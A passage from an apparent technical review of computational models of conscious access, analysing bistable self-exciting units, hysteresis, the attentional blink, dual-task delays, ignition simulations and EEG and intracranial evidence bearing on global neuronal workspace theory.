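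Self-excitation helps activity outlast the stimulus because it lowers the net leak k. The table shows what happens to a winner whose activity is 1 when its input stops.

| Net leak k | After 1 time constant | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.72 |

The winner holds its level only if its net leak is exactly zero, which takes very fine tuning. If the time constant is 100 milliseconds, a unit's self-excitation must match its decay to within about 0.1 per cent for the unit to lose no more than a tenth of its activity in ten seconds. Such a unit would also hold the faint trace of a barely visible stimulus as faithfully as the strong trace of an obvious one, and its level would drift as noise accumulated.

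With a negative net leak, activity grows by itself, and nothing in the equation stops it. Chance fluctuations grow too, so the network would eventually become active without any stimulus. A cap on each unit's output would limit the growth, but a useful memory also needs a low-activity state in which small fluctuations die away.

### A unit with two stable states

A unit that excites itself through a saturating response has both a ceiling and a stable low state. Its activity obeys

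τ dx/dt = −x + S(x + I), where S(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u − 0.5)/0.1)).

S is an S-shaped curve that is close to 0 when u is small, reaches 0.5 when u is 0.5, and levels off just below 1. The unit excites itself because its own activity appears inside S along with the input.

Without input, the unit's activity x stays constant if x = S(x), which happens at about 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. If activity starts at 0.6, S is 0.73, so excitation exceeds decay and activity rises to 0.993. If it starts at 0.4, S is 0.27, and activity falls to 0.007. The low and high states are therefore stable, while the state at 0.5 is unstable and separates them. Having two stable states under the same input is called bistability.

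This unit avoids the accumulator's difficulty because the slope of S varies with activity. At 0.5 the slope is 2.5, so the unit behaves like an accumulator with a net leak of 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and its activity moves away from the boundary. Near the two stable states the slope is only about 0.07, which gives a net leak of about 0.93, so small disturbances die away and neither state requires decay to match self-excitation exactly.

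Now give the unit an input of 0.5 for one time constant, starting from the low state. Its activity crosses 0.5 after about 0.8 time constants, and when the input ends it continues to 0.993 and stays there. The input is zero both before and after the stimulus, but the unit is low before and high afterwards. This dependence on history is hysteresis. To switch the unit off, something has to inhibit it. A lasting inhibition of more than about 0.18 is enough, as is a pulse of 0.5 that lasts slightly more than 0.8 time constants. (By symmetry, a lasting excitatory input has to exceed the same value of 0.18 to switch the unit on.)

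The unit's stability means that its final activity doesn't reflect how strong the stimulus was, since every stimulus that pushes it past the boundary leaves it at 0.993. A coalition could still preserve the details of a content in the pattern of which units are on.

### The attentional blink

In the attentional blink, one stimulus seems to block the next. People looking for two targets in a rapid stream of items often miss the second if it appears within 500 milliseconds of the first (Jacoby, Visser and colleagues, 2011, *No Evidence for Early Modulation of Evoked Responses in Primary Visual Cortex*).

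Two self-exciting units can produce this kind of blocking. Suppose each inhibits the other with a strength of 0.5, and a brief stimulus has already switched on unit 1. Unit 2 then receives a stimulus of 0.5, which would switch it on if it were alone. Unit 1's inhibition cancels nearly all of this input, so unit 2's activity stays below 0.01 and it keeps no trace of the stimulus afterwards. A stimulus of 0.8 would switch unit 2 on if it lasted long enough, and unit 2 would then switch unit 1 off.

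Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux's model of the blink works on a similar principle, but its two pathways compete only at the last two of their four stages. Maia and Cleeremans explain that the first target activates all four stages, and the recurrent connections briefly sustain this activity. If a second target arrives during this period, the lingering activity competes with it at the two highest stages, and the network cannot process the second target effectively.

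Maia and Cleeremans think the model lacks an important component, a sustained signal from prefrontal cortex that represents what the person is looking for. Other models of attention include this signal, but in this one the only top-down influence on the second target is activity left over from the first. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux acknowledged that they would need such a signal to explain a wider range of results. In a real experiment, after all, something has to specify which items in the stream are targets.

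Some evidence supports placing the competition at late stages. Brain scans had shown reduced activity in primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, during the blink. This reduction would count against the model if the blink weakened the first wave of signals from the eyes, but not if later feedback from higher areas caused it. Jacoby and colleagues used irrelevant probe stimuli and electrical recordings from the scalp to distinguish these possibilities, and found no evidence of an early change.

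Lamy (2017) reports in a conference abstract, *Consciousness at a Price*, that consciously perceiving the first event is necessary and sufficient for impaired processing of the second, while spatial attention to the first is neither. If this holds up, it fits the workspace account well, because a first stimulus that gets attention but not access should leave the higher stages free.

The ordinary accumulator also produces a blink, even though its winner never sustains itself, so the blink alone doesn't show that the brain has two stable states. With β = 2 and k = 1, a winner that stands at 1 when its input stops keeps a rival with an input of 0.9 silent for another 0.8 time constants, the time the winner's activity takes to decay to 0.45. With a time constant of 600 milliseconds, the winner would block a brief second target for nearly half a second, and the network would then recover.

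The two self-exciting units have the opposite problem, since unit 1 stays on indefinitely and the blink never ends. Fatigue of the kind used in models of binocular rivalry would fix this. If unit 1's fatigue builds towards the equivalent of an inhibition of 0.3, with a time constant of 400 milliseconds, it passes 0.18 after about 370 milliseconds, at which point the high state disappears and unit 1 switches off.

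The existence of a blink is not enough to tell these mechanisms apart. Dehaene and colleagues also predicted from their model that the second target should pass from unseen to seen in an all-or-none way, and they report confirming this in human subjects.

### Delays between two tasks

Processing of a second stimulus may also be delayed. In experiments on the psychological refractory period, people see or hear two stimuli in quick succession and make a different response to each. When the interval is short, the second response is delayed, while the first is largely unaffected. *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking* describes the effect as robust even when the two tasks use different senses and different kinds of movement, which suggests the delay arises at a central stage that chooses responses for one task at a time.

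*The Brain's Router* (Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues, including Dehaene, 2010) models how such a stage could arise, using a network of spiking neurons, which communicate by individual pulses as real neurons do. Two sensory pathways, one for each task, lead to a "router" that connects stimuli to responses. Neurons in the router add up sensory evidence until they trigger a response, but they do so effectively only if "task-setting" neurons for the relevant task are active. The task-setting neurons for the two tasks compete, and only one set can win at a time.

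Each stimulus lasts 100 milliseconds and raises firing in the first sensory layer from about 2 to about 40 spikes per second. The response lasts longer at each successive layer, and at the top of the sensory pathway the recurrent connections are strong enough to act as a working memory. The network also contains a bistable circuit that fixes the order of the tasks. A 100-millisecond pulse, delivered 300 milliseconds before the first stimulus, switches this circuit into a state that it maintains by exciting itself. In this state, the circuit suppresses the task-setting neurons for the second task until the response to the first task resets it.

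Zylberberg and colleagues simulated twelve intervals between the stimuli, from 0 to 800 milliseconds. At short intervals, each extra millisecond shortened the second response time by a millisecond. This levelled off after about 300 milliseconds, as it does in people. The first response time didn't change with the interval, and the network made errors on fewer than 0.1 per cent of trials.

The one-for-one relation follows from the queue. If the router becomes free at a fixed time after the first stimulus, delaying the second stimulus by 50 milliseconds shortens its wait by 50 milliseconds.

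Two changes that made the second task harder showed where the queue forms. Adding a sensory layer to the second task did not slow its response at short intervals, because the extra processing happened while the task was already waiting. Making the sensory evidence for the second response more ambiguous slowed it at every interval, because the router could not begin to weigh that evidence until it was free. Human response times show the same pattern.

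During the wait, neurons late in the second sensory pathway keep the second stimulus active in what Zylberberg and colleagues call a "local memory". The stimulus becomes available to the motor neurons only after the router takes it up. Activity in the network can therefore be sustained without gaining access, so sustained activity can be only one of several conditions for access. A modeller who found a self-sustaining unit in a small network would still have to show that it belonged to the winning coalition rather than to a buffer like this one.

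The self-sustaining activity also made the network keep repeating its response unless something stopped it. Zylberberg and colleagues therefore added connections through which a response inhibits the sensory, router and task-setting neurons that produced it.

### Whether hysteresis explains both effects

In *How and to what end may consciousness contribute to action?*, Cruse and Schilling (2013) compare this model with their own, much simpler network, which controls a six-legged walking robot. They suggest that the attentional blink and the delay between tasks are "basic properties of a WTA [winner-take-all] network with hysteresis properties", and that both effects depend on the delay, strength and duration of the stimuli. They expect their network could show both effects qualitatively, but concede that it is too coarse for a comparable quantitative simulation.

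The two self-exciting units support part of the suggestion. Once unit 1 is on, it keeps unit 2 off, and whether a second stimulus can overcome this depends on its strength and duration. But in the blink the second stimulus is lost, while in the refractory period the response to it is only delayed. The same competing units can produce either outcome, depending on whether a buffer holds the second stimulus, so hysteresis in the competition does not determine which occurs. Suppose something switches unit 1 off five time constants after the first stimulus. Without a buffer, if the second stimulus arrives at one time constant and ends at two, unit 2 never switches on. If a buffer keeps supplying the second stimulus until after unit 1 has gone off, unit 2 switches on late, and its delay shrinks one for one as the second stimulus arrives later.

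The suggestion also doesn't explain recovery. A winner-take-all network with hysteresis tends to keep its winner, but both effects require the winner to give way after a while. Zylberberg and colleagues achieved this with a reset. Fatigue would also work, and the accumulator shows that slow decay without hysteresis is enough for the attentional blink.

People often do report the second target if it comes directly after the first, a finding Lamy lists among the core characteristics of the blink. When two targets arrive almost together, a winner-take-all network might select either, but it shouldn't select both as separate winners. The two targets could perhaps join a single coalition if the second arrives before the first has suppressed its rivals. That would be consistent with workspace theory, but it requires either excitation between the targets or a shared partner, and the plain winner-take-all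 network has neither.

Cruse and Schilling are therefore right that a winner that stays active can obstruct processing of the next stimulus, and that a very simple mechanism is enough for this. Their suggestion doesn't explain why people miss the second stimulus in one experiment but only respond late to it in the other, or why the obstruction ends when it does.

### How long the activity has to last

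The texts quoted at the start of this report give durations from about 100 milliseconds to an arbitrary length of time. Cruse and Schilling cite a study by Benjamin Libet and colleagues in which direct electrical stimulation of the cortex had to last at least 500 milliseconds before people could report feeling anything. This doesn't settle how long activity must continue after the stimulus, because the 500 milliseconds is a minimum for the input. A network might need a long input to switch on without needing to stay on for long afterwards.

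In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), Dehaene writes that workspace areas "amplify, hold online, and propagate" information from the senses. This suggests something like the self-exciting unit, whose activity would stay at 0.993 for as long as a person sees an object. But when proponents of the theory had to commit to a prediction about a stimulus that stays in view, they did not predict such sustained activity.

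The Cogitate Consortium tested global neuronal workspace theory against integrated information theory. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as an irreducible whole, and its proponents expect to find consciousness mainly in the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories, including Dehaene, agreed on the predictions and on what would count as failure before seeing the results. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in advance in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*.

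Global workspace theory predicted that prefrontal cortex would ignite briefly, about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a stimulus appeared, and then return to baseline even though the person still saw the stimulus. When the stimulus disappeared, prefrontal cortex would ignite again to register the blank screen. Between the two ignitions, the brain would store the content in a "silent" form, without continued firing. Integrated information theory instead predicted that activity in the back of the cortex would continue for as long as the person saw the stimulus.

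The workspace prediction does not fit easily with the second access condition. In an accumulator or a network of self-exciting units, only activity changes. Once it returns to baseline, no record of the winner remains. Silent storage would require something else to change temporarily, such as the strength of the connections.

It also raises a difficulty within the theory, because the consortium's summary of the prediction describes the silent state as non-conscious, yet the experience is supposed to continue from one ignition to the next. In Mudrik and colleagues, Dehaene also lists information in dormant synaptic connections as non-conscious. A defender could reply that someone remains conscious of a face as long as nothing has replaced it in the workspace, whether or not neurons are still firing. On that view, sustained activity is needed to make a content conscious but not to keep it conscious.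 Maia and Cleeremans would probably disagree, since they hypothesise that conscious representations depend on active firing.

The results appeared in Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The study recruited 256 people. Of these, 120 had functional MRI scans, 102 had their brains' magnetic fields recorded, and 34 were patients with epilepsy who had electrodes inside their skulls. Participants viewed clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds, and looked for a few specified targets. The main analysis of timing used stimuli from categories irrelevant to the current task, to separate brain activity related to seeing the stimulus from activity related to performing the task.

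The electrodes inside the skull gave the clearest results on timing. Of 655 electrodes in prefrontal cortex, 123 responded when a stimulus appeared. None showed the predicted combination of a response at onset and another at offset. The same analysis found this combination at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. A more exploratory search found one prefrontal electrode with responses at both times, but they came after 0.15 seconds, earlier than predicted.

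In the back of the cortex, 25 of 657 electrodes showed activity that lasted as long as the stimulus. This met the criterion for integrated information theory, although only 8 of the 53 face-selective electrodes were among those 25. The theory failed a different test, because Ferrante and colleagues did not find the sustained synchrony it predicted within the back of the cortex.

They also trained a program to tell from the recordings whether a person was looking at a face or an object. With electrodes in the back of the cortex, its accuracy stayed above 95 per cent for roughly as long as the stimulus lasted. With prefrontal electrodes, its accuracy was about 70 per cent, and only for about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The prefrontal electrodes did not reveal which way a face was turned, although people could see this clearly.

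Ferrante and colleagues consider the missing response at stimulus offset the most substantial challenge to workspace theory. They argue that weak signals are unlikely to explain it, since prefrontal cortex responded strongly to the onset of the same stimuli. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later commentary, agrees that insensitivity cannot explain the result.

Workspace theorists replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*. They stress that the study confirmed ignition between 200 and 800 milliseconds after stimulus onset, regardless of the stimulus's duration or relevance to the task. They also point out that every stimulus was clearly visible, so the study could not test the theory's most central predictions, which are about how conscious and non-conscious processing differ.

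The second point is fair, and it also limits what the onset responses show. Without a comparison with unseen stimuli, a prefrontal response to a visible face might reflect access, or it might reflect processing that would have happened even if the face had gone unseen. Neither point explains the missing response at offset. People presumably noticed that the picture had gone, and the theory's proponents had agreed beforehand that this should produce an ignition. This weakens the reply they could make, that people paid no attention to the blank screen and so it never entered the workspace.

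The brevity of the prefrontal response matters as much for the second access condition as its absence at offset. A self-exciting unit without fatigue would have stayed on throughout a 1.5-second stimulus and after it ended. The lasting activity in the back of the cortex doesn't show self-maintenance either, because its duration varied with the stimulus's, and an ordinary leaky unit also stays active while its input continues. Gaillard and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence of activity that outlasts its cause, because the effects of unmasked words in the brain lasted many times longer than the words themselves.

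Both findings would fit an active state that lasts a few hundred milliseconds and then ends, whether the stimulus is long gone or still present. The fatigue in the example above would end the activity after the stimulus has gone, but not while it is still present. With a stimulus of 0.5, fatigue of 0.3 leaves a net input of 0.2, and the unit stays on. For the unit to turn off during the stimulus, either the fatigue would have to be stronger or the signal from sensory areas would have to weaken.

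The duration may also depend on the task. Ferrante and colleagues found that prefrontal information about faces and objects was stronger, more stable and longer lasting when the stimuli belonged to a category that mattered for the task, though it still did not return when the stimulus disappeared. Dehaene's "arbitrary duration" may describe how long the workspace can hold a content when a task requires it, while access itself takes a few hundred milliseconds. On this reading, a network would need a winner that can sustain its own activity for a few hundred milliseconds, and some way to prolong or end that activity. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from individual neurons more widely than in patients.

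## Ignition as a sudden change of state

A winner-take-all network can turn a slight advantage into complete victory. In ignition, by contrast, a slight rise in a single stimulus takes activity from weak to strong, whether or not the stimulus has a rival. The two effects are easy to confuse because both are nonlinear, meaning that the response is out of proportion to the change that caused it. The accumulator amplifies differences between rivals but does not ignite.

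In the earlier example with β = 2 and k = 1, swapping the inputs of 1 and 0.9 also swaps the winner and the loser if the units start from zero. A change of 0.1 in each input then changes each unit's final activity by 1. But a lone unit or a winner settles at I/k, so doubling its input only doubles its activity. Inputs of 0.01 and 0.009 still produce a winner, with an activity of 0.01, so the accumulator would produce a winner even when the stimuli are far too faint for anyone to see.

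The accumulator can jump if a rival already occupies it. Suppose unit 2 is active alone at 0.9 and inhibits unit 1 by 1.8. As unit 1's input rises slowly from zero, nothing happens until the input passes 1.8. Unit 1 then starts to rise, which weakens unit 2, and unit 1 climbs to about 1.8 while unit 2 falls silent. A recording from unit 1 alone would look like ignition. But the jump comes from the rivalry, because without unit 2 the same slow rise in input would have raised unit 1 smoothly. Takeovers of this kind might satisfy someone who believed that the workspace always holds some content. But the neuronal simulations described below also ignite from a quiet state, with nothing to displace.

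### Where a self-exciting unit jumps

The self-exciting unit introduced earlier, which settles where x = S(x + I), jumps without any rival. To find out where, one can ask what input would hold the unit at a given level of activity. Inverting the S-shaped curve gives

I = 0.5 − x + 0.1 ln(x/(1 − x)).

When x is small, the right-hand side increases with x, so slightly more input holds the unit at slightly more activity. This continues up to the largest input that can hold the unit in its low state. At that point the right-hand side stops increasing, so its slope is zero:

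−1 + 0.1/(x(1 − x)) = 0, or x(1 − x) = 0.1.

The solutions are x = 0.113 and x = 0.887. Putting them into the equation for I gives inputs of 0.181 and −0.181, the limits mentioned earlier for switching the unit on and off. The low state doesn't exist above 0.181, and the high state doesn't exist below −0.181. Each limit is a bifurcation, where a small change in the input makes a stable state appear or disappear.

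| Input | Low state | High state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.997 |
| 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.998 |
| 0.18 | 0.098 | 0.999 |
| 0.19 | none | 0.999 |

Raising the input from 0 to 0.18 moves a resting unit by less than 0.1. The next 0.01 moves it by 0.9.

The condition x(1 − x) = 0.1 also means that the net leak is zero at the steady state. The slope of S there is 10x(1 − x), so the slope is 1 when the condition holds, and self-excitation cancels decay. In the accumulator, the net leak is the same at every level of activity, so a rise in activity can never move a unit from a region where decay is stronger than self-excitation to one where it is weaker.

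The jump is also sudden in time, though it comes after a delay. With a steady input of 0.19, the unit takes about twelve time constants to rise from 0.007 to 0.2, but fewer than three to go from 0.2 to 0.8. By contrast, an accumulator unit without a rival rises fastest at the start and slows as the leak grows to match the input.

Self-excitation doesn't guarantee a jump. The 0.1 in the equation for S sets how gradual the S-shaped curve is. If w replaces it, the condition becomes x(1 − x) = w. Since x(1 − x) can never exceed 0.25, a unit with w above 0.25 has no bifurcation. If w is 0.26, just above this limit, changing the unit's input from −0.02 to 0.02 raises its activity from 0.3 to 0.7. This would look like a jump in most experiments, but the unit can rest at any level in between.

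### Feedback between levels

In their 2005 simulation, Dehaene and Changeux obtained ignition from spiking neurons. Their network has four levels, from a sensory area up to the highest association area, and each level has one column of neurons for each of two stimuli. A column contains 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory neurons, arranged to imitate the layers of the cortex and the connected part of the thalamus. The two columns at each level inhibit each other. Fast connections carry signals up one level at a time, and slower ones carry signals from each level to all lower levels. The downward connections are twice as strong between columns for the same stimulus as between columns for different stimuli.

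A column by itself did not ignite. It fired while its stimulus lasted, and then its activity quickly dropped. In the full network, a very brief stimulus sent a pulse up through the levels, and the pulse then died out. When the stimulus lasted longer than a critical duration, the higher levels became active enough to excite the lower levels that had activated them, and the whole assembly went on firing for 200 to 300 milliseconds. The sensory area then showed two peaks of firing, one as the signal went up and one as the feedback came down.

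When Dehaene and Changeux switched off the downward connections, the second peak disappeared and activity again lasted only as long as the stimulus. The network lost ignition even though its columns still inhibited their rivals, so winner-take-all competition had not produced it. Weakening the connections instead of removing them raised the critical duration until no stimulus could ignite the network.

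The critical duration also depended on a current that Dehaene and Changeux used to represent arousal. At the highest of three settings, a stimulus of 5 milliseconds could ignite the network. At the middle setting it took 15 milliseconds, and at the lowest more than 30. Varying the intensity of the stimulus instead of its duration gave similar results. At the lowest of these settings, the network was silent before the stimulus ignited it. With still less arousal, even long and intense stimuli got no further than the first stages.

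Near the critical duration, identical stimuli had different effects. Dehaene and Changeux presented the same 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times. The first peak appeared on most trials. The second was sometimes strong and sometimes absent, and the firing rates fell into two separate groups. This version of the simulation contained no randomness, so the difference must have come from what the neurons were doing when the stimulus arrived. Ignition was more likely if the signal reached the sensory area when an ongoing oscillation had brought its neurons closer to firing. This timing was the only one of several predictors that was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p < 0.045).

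Moderate spontaneous activity therefore helps a stimulus enter the workspace, but stronger spontaneous activity can block it. At high arousal the network ignited by itself, starting at the top level and moving down, and one assembly followed another in a steady stream. A stimulus that arrived during a rival's spontaneous ignition produced only the first peak. If it arrived just beforehand, it ignited normally and the spontaneous ignition did not happen. Dehaene and Changeux suggest that a train of thought could make someone miss a stimulus in the same way.

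They describe ignition as a first-order transition, a term from physics for changes such as boiling, in which a quantity jumps from one value to another. When the model's arousal current passes its own threshold, by contrast, oscillations appear suddenly at about 30 to 35 cycles per second, but their size grows smoothly from zero. The network can therefore be more or less awake, but a particular stimulus either gains access or does not.

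Ignition in Dehaene and Changeux's model ended because the excitatory neurons adapted, becoming harder to excite as they fired. Adaptation of this sort would let a self-exciting unit switch itself off. When Dehaene and Changeux removed it, the activity continued almost indefinitely, so the duration of 200 to 300 milliseconds reflects their choice of settings and is not a prediction. A plain winner-take-all network also lacks adaptation, but it fails to ignite because it has no excitation running from higher levels back to lower ones.

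### Ignition in a map of the monkey cortex

Dehaene and Changeux designed their hierarchy themselves. *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues, including Dehaene, 2025) instead uses a model based on measured connections between 40 areas of the macaque cortex. Each area has two excitatory populations and one inhibitory population. Excitation is stronger in areas whose neurons have more dendritic spines, the small protrusions that receive most excitatory signals.

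The simulated task was to detect a faint stimulus, a 50-millisecond current into primary visual cortex (V1). Activity in V1 rose in proportion to the current and then returned to baseline, whether or not the model detected the stimulus. In prefrontal area 9/46d, activity after about 200 milliseconds was either high or low, and the high level did not depend on the strength of the stimulus. Klatzmann and colleagues counted a trial as a detection if activity in this area stayed above 15 spikes per second. A stronger stimulus made detection more likely, but for any given stimulus, only random noise determined whether the model detected it.

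The model was tuned to give area 9/46d two stable states. About 17 areas turned out to have them, mostly in frontal and parietal cortex, because of how the measured connections link these areas. This wider pattern is more impressive than the behaviour of 9/46d because nobody had built it in.

Klatzmann and colleagues explained the outcome by reducing the model to one excitatory and one inhibitory population. On a graph of inhibition against excitation, one curve shows where excitation stays constant and another shows where inhibition does. The network is at a steady state where the curves cross. Before the stimulus they cross three times, with excitation near 0, at about 0.2 and at about 0.5. Only the outer two states are stable. The stimulus lifts the excitation curve until only the highest crossing is left, and activity begins to climb towards it at a speed that varies with the noise. When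 the stimulus ends, the curves return to their old positions. If activity has already passed the middle crossing, it continues to the high state; otherwise it falls back to the low one.

Klatzmann and colleagues call this a dynamic bifurcation because the low state disappears only while the stimulus is present. The self-exciting unit, whose middle crossing is at 0.5, does the same when it briefly receives an input above 0.181. In both cases, a failed stimulus can still raise activity noticeably before it returns to baseline, as happened in 9/46d on some missed trials.

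In the full model, unlike in a single unit, strong connections between areas could make V1 ignite along with prefrontal cortex. Klatzmann and colleagues searched through arrangements of two types of receptor for the transmitter glutamate, fast AMPA receptors and slow NMDA receptors. With some arrangements no area had sustained activity, and with others the entire cortex did. Sustained activity was confined to the association areas only when connections running up the hierarchy excited mainly excitatory cells, chiefly through AMPA receptors. Connections running down also had to reach both excitatory and inhibitory cells, with a larger contribution from NMDA receptors.

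The mix of receptors within each area also mattered. When NMDA receptors carried only a fifth of the local excitation, frontal and parietal areas fired at an unrealistic 173 spikes per second. When they carried four fifths, the rate fell to 40 spikes per second. When they carried all of it, the two stable states disappeared.

These settings imply that NMDA receptors should make up a smaller share of the total in higher areas, because lower areas receive so much feedback. In the model, the correlation between an area's place in the hierarchy and its NMDA share was −0.71. Klatzmann and colleagues compared this with receptor counts from 109 regions of the macaque cortex. The counts came from autoradiography, in which radioactive molecules attach to a particular receptor in slices of tissue and show how much of it is there. Higher areas had more of both receptors per neuron, but AMPA receptors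 increased more, so the NMDA share fell, with a correlation of −0.81. When Klatzmann and colleagues adjusted the model to match the measured shares, frontal and parietal areas still ignited and V1 did not.

This is better evidence than a fit to the recordings the model was meant to reproduce, and the model versions without realistic ignition lacked the gradient, but the evidence is still indirect. Studies of human tissue had already found a falling NMDA share, so the prediction wasn't entirely blind. The receptor counts are also totals for each area, whereas the model's explanation depends on which receptors are at which connections. Nobody has measured that, and the adjusted model kept its earlier assumptions about the connections between areas. Klatzmann and colleagues add that their account of the activity could be right even if ignition is not a sign of conscious access.

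In a plain winner-take-all network, every unit obeys the same equation. In Klatzmann and colleagues' model, areas differ in their connections and in how strongly they excite themselves, so one stimulus has a graded effect in V1 and an all-or-none effect in prefrontal cortex. The simulation leaves out competition. It presents one stimulus at a time, the reduced model has no rival population, and Klatzmann and colleagues leave binocular rivalry and the attentional blink for future work. This is close to the reverse of the accumulator, which has competition without ignition.

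### All-or-none activity in people

Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, looked for such a jump in twelve people. A digit flashed for 16 milliseconds, and a mask of letters appeared around its position 16 to 100 milliseconds after the digit's onset. Participants judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, then rated its visibility on a continuous scale.

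Participants mostly used the two ends of the scale. The fewest ratings fell about a quarter of the way along, so Del Cul and colleagues took this point as the boundary between "not seen" and "seen". Only 0.3 per cent of ratings were above the boundary when there was no digit, compared with 97.4 per cent at the longest delay. The proportion of digits seen rose steeply between delays of 33 and 66 milliseconds, with an average threshold of 43.9 milliseconds.

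Scalp electrodes showed at what stage of processing this steep rise appeared. Two of the early responses hardly changed with the delay, and others grew as the delay increased, but without the steep rise in the middle. Only the P3, a late positive wave, followed the same S-shaped curve as the reports, and its responses at different delays diverged sharply at about 270 to 300 milliseconds. Del Cul and colleagues also compared seen and unseen digits at a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds. Brain activity was the same for both until about 270 milliseconds, then became stronger for seen digits.

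At the 50-millisecond delay, unseen digits still produced more P3-like activity than a mask without a digit, and participants compared them with 5 more accurately than by guessing. This counts against a strict all-or-none view on which an unseen stimulus leaves late activity at its baseline. It would be expected from a dynamic bifurcation, since activity can rise part of the way to the boundary and then fall back. Del Cul and colleagues conclude that an unseen stimulus can briefly and weakly activate many areas, including those that produce the P3.

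### Why a steep curve isn't enough

Smoothly varying activity can lead to all-or-none reports, so a steep S-shaped curve does not by itself show that the brain has two stable states. The table compares two systems that produce exactly the same reports. In the graded system, activity equals stimulus strength plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and people say "seen" whenever activity exceeds 0.5. In the two-state system, activity is always either 0 or 1.

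| Stimulus | Reported as seen | Graded activity: mean (standard deviation) | Two-state activity: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 0.30 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.15) |
| 0.4 | 16% | 0.40 (0.10) | 0.16 (0.37) |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 (0.10) | 0.50 (0.50) |
| 0.6 | 84% | 0.60 (0.10) | 0.84 (0.37) |
| 0.7 | 98% | 0.70 (0.10) | 0.98 (0.15) |

A difference between seen and unseen trials, like the one Del Cul and colleagues found in the P3, is compatible with either system. With a stimulus of 0.5, even the graded system's activity averages 0.58 on trials reported as seen and 0.42 on those reported as unseen, because a trial counts as seen when noise pushes activity above the criterion.

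The S-shaped curve of the P3 itself is stronger evidence, because average activity in the graded system follows a straight line. But a different graded system could also produce that curve. The unit with w = 0.26, for example, has only one stable state for each input but responds very steeply around the middle of its range.

The two differ in how much activity varies from trial to trial. In the two-state system, the variation is greatest near the threshold, where strong and weak responses to the same stimulus are equally common. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) used this as their test in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*. They played French vowels in continuous noise to twenty people, at several levels around the threshold of hearing, and asked them to identify each vowel and rate how audible it was.

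In every participant, the ratings varied most near the threshold, where the average distribution had two peaks. Brain activity recorded from the scalp showed the same pattern, but only starting about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the vowel. Sergent and colleagues then fitted statistical models to the individual trials. A model with a single, graded response did best for the first 250 milliseconds. A model with two kinds of response did best for most of the time between 250 and 700 milliseconds, with a probability above 95 per cent. The graded model then did best again until about 900 milliseconds. Klatzmann and colleagues' simulated trials also change from one group to two, but after only about 100 milliseconds, a timing they compare with the earlier responses of monkeys.

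Sergent and colleagues fitted the two-response model without using people's reports, yet it predicted from brain activity which vowels they would report hearing. It scored above 0.75 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, so the two groups of trials are unlikely to be an artifact of the recordings.

But reporting is a choice between distinct options, so the decision might cause the split. To check this, Sergent and colleagues played the same sounds while participants did unrelated tasks. The variation still peaked at intermediate sound levels after about 300 milliseconds. Participants also had to say what was on their minds at random moments, and they mentioned the sound 19 per cent of the time. Brain activity between 250 and 700 milliseconds after a vowel predicted these answers better than chance. But the P3-like wave disappeared when the sounds were irrelevant to the task. Del Cul and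 colleagues' P3 may therefore have reflected their participants' judgements as well as access.

The experiment is stronger evidence for two kinds of trial than for two stable states. Sergent and colleagues call their model a bifurcation model, but it describes a mixture of responses without specifying what produces it. Lapses of attention could also mix strong and weak responses, though they should then cause misses even at the loudest levels. A more direct test of bistability would be to strengthen a stimulus slowly until people notice it and then weaken it again. A bistable system should show hysteresis, meaning that the content stays active at stimulus levels too weak to have activated it.

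Findings also differ on the unseen or unheard trials. Sergent and colleagues' model predicts that late activity on these trials will be the same as when there is no stimulus, and their data from 300 to 400 milliseconds fit that prediction closely. Del Cul and colleagues, however, found extra late activity for unseen digits. The results may both be right, since the tasks and measures differ, but a single strict rule would not cover them.

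People's strong responses also do not exactly match the high state of a self-exciting unit, which barely changes with the input. Among the vowels that participants heard, louder ones produced more activity. Scalp recordings combine signals from many areas, and some of those areas may respond in a graded way, as V1 does in Klatzmann and colleagues' model.

Electrodes inside the brain can show more precisely whether the change is abrupt. Gaillard and colleagues found that responses to masked and unmasked words began to differ after about 150 milliseconds and then separated gradually. They had expected this because they were comparing heavily masked words with clearly visible ones. Averaging across trials would also produce a gradual rise if each trial contained a sudden jump at a different moment. The gradual separation is therefore only weak evidence against ignition, but it isn't evidence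 of a sudden jump either.

### Spreading near a critical point

Trials could also fall into two groups even if the system does not have two stable states. Suppose each active unit activates σ others on average, and the exact number varies at random. If σ is 1 or less, activity eventually dies out. If σ is larger, activity may keep spreading. Starting from one active unit, the chance that it keeps spreading is 0.18 when σ is 1.1 and 0.31 when σ is 1.2 (assuming that the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the usual one for independent random events). This chance rises smoothly from zero as σ passes 1, but on any one trial activity either dies out or keeps spreading. Stronger stimuli succeed more often, since activity that starts with five units at σ = 1.2 keeps spreading on 85 per cent of trials.

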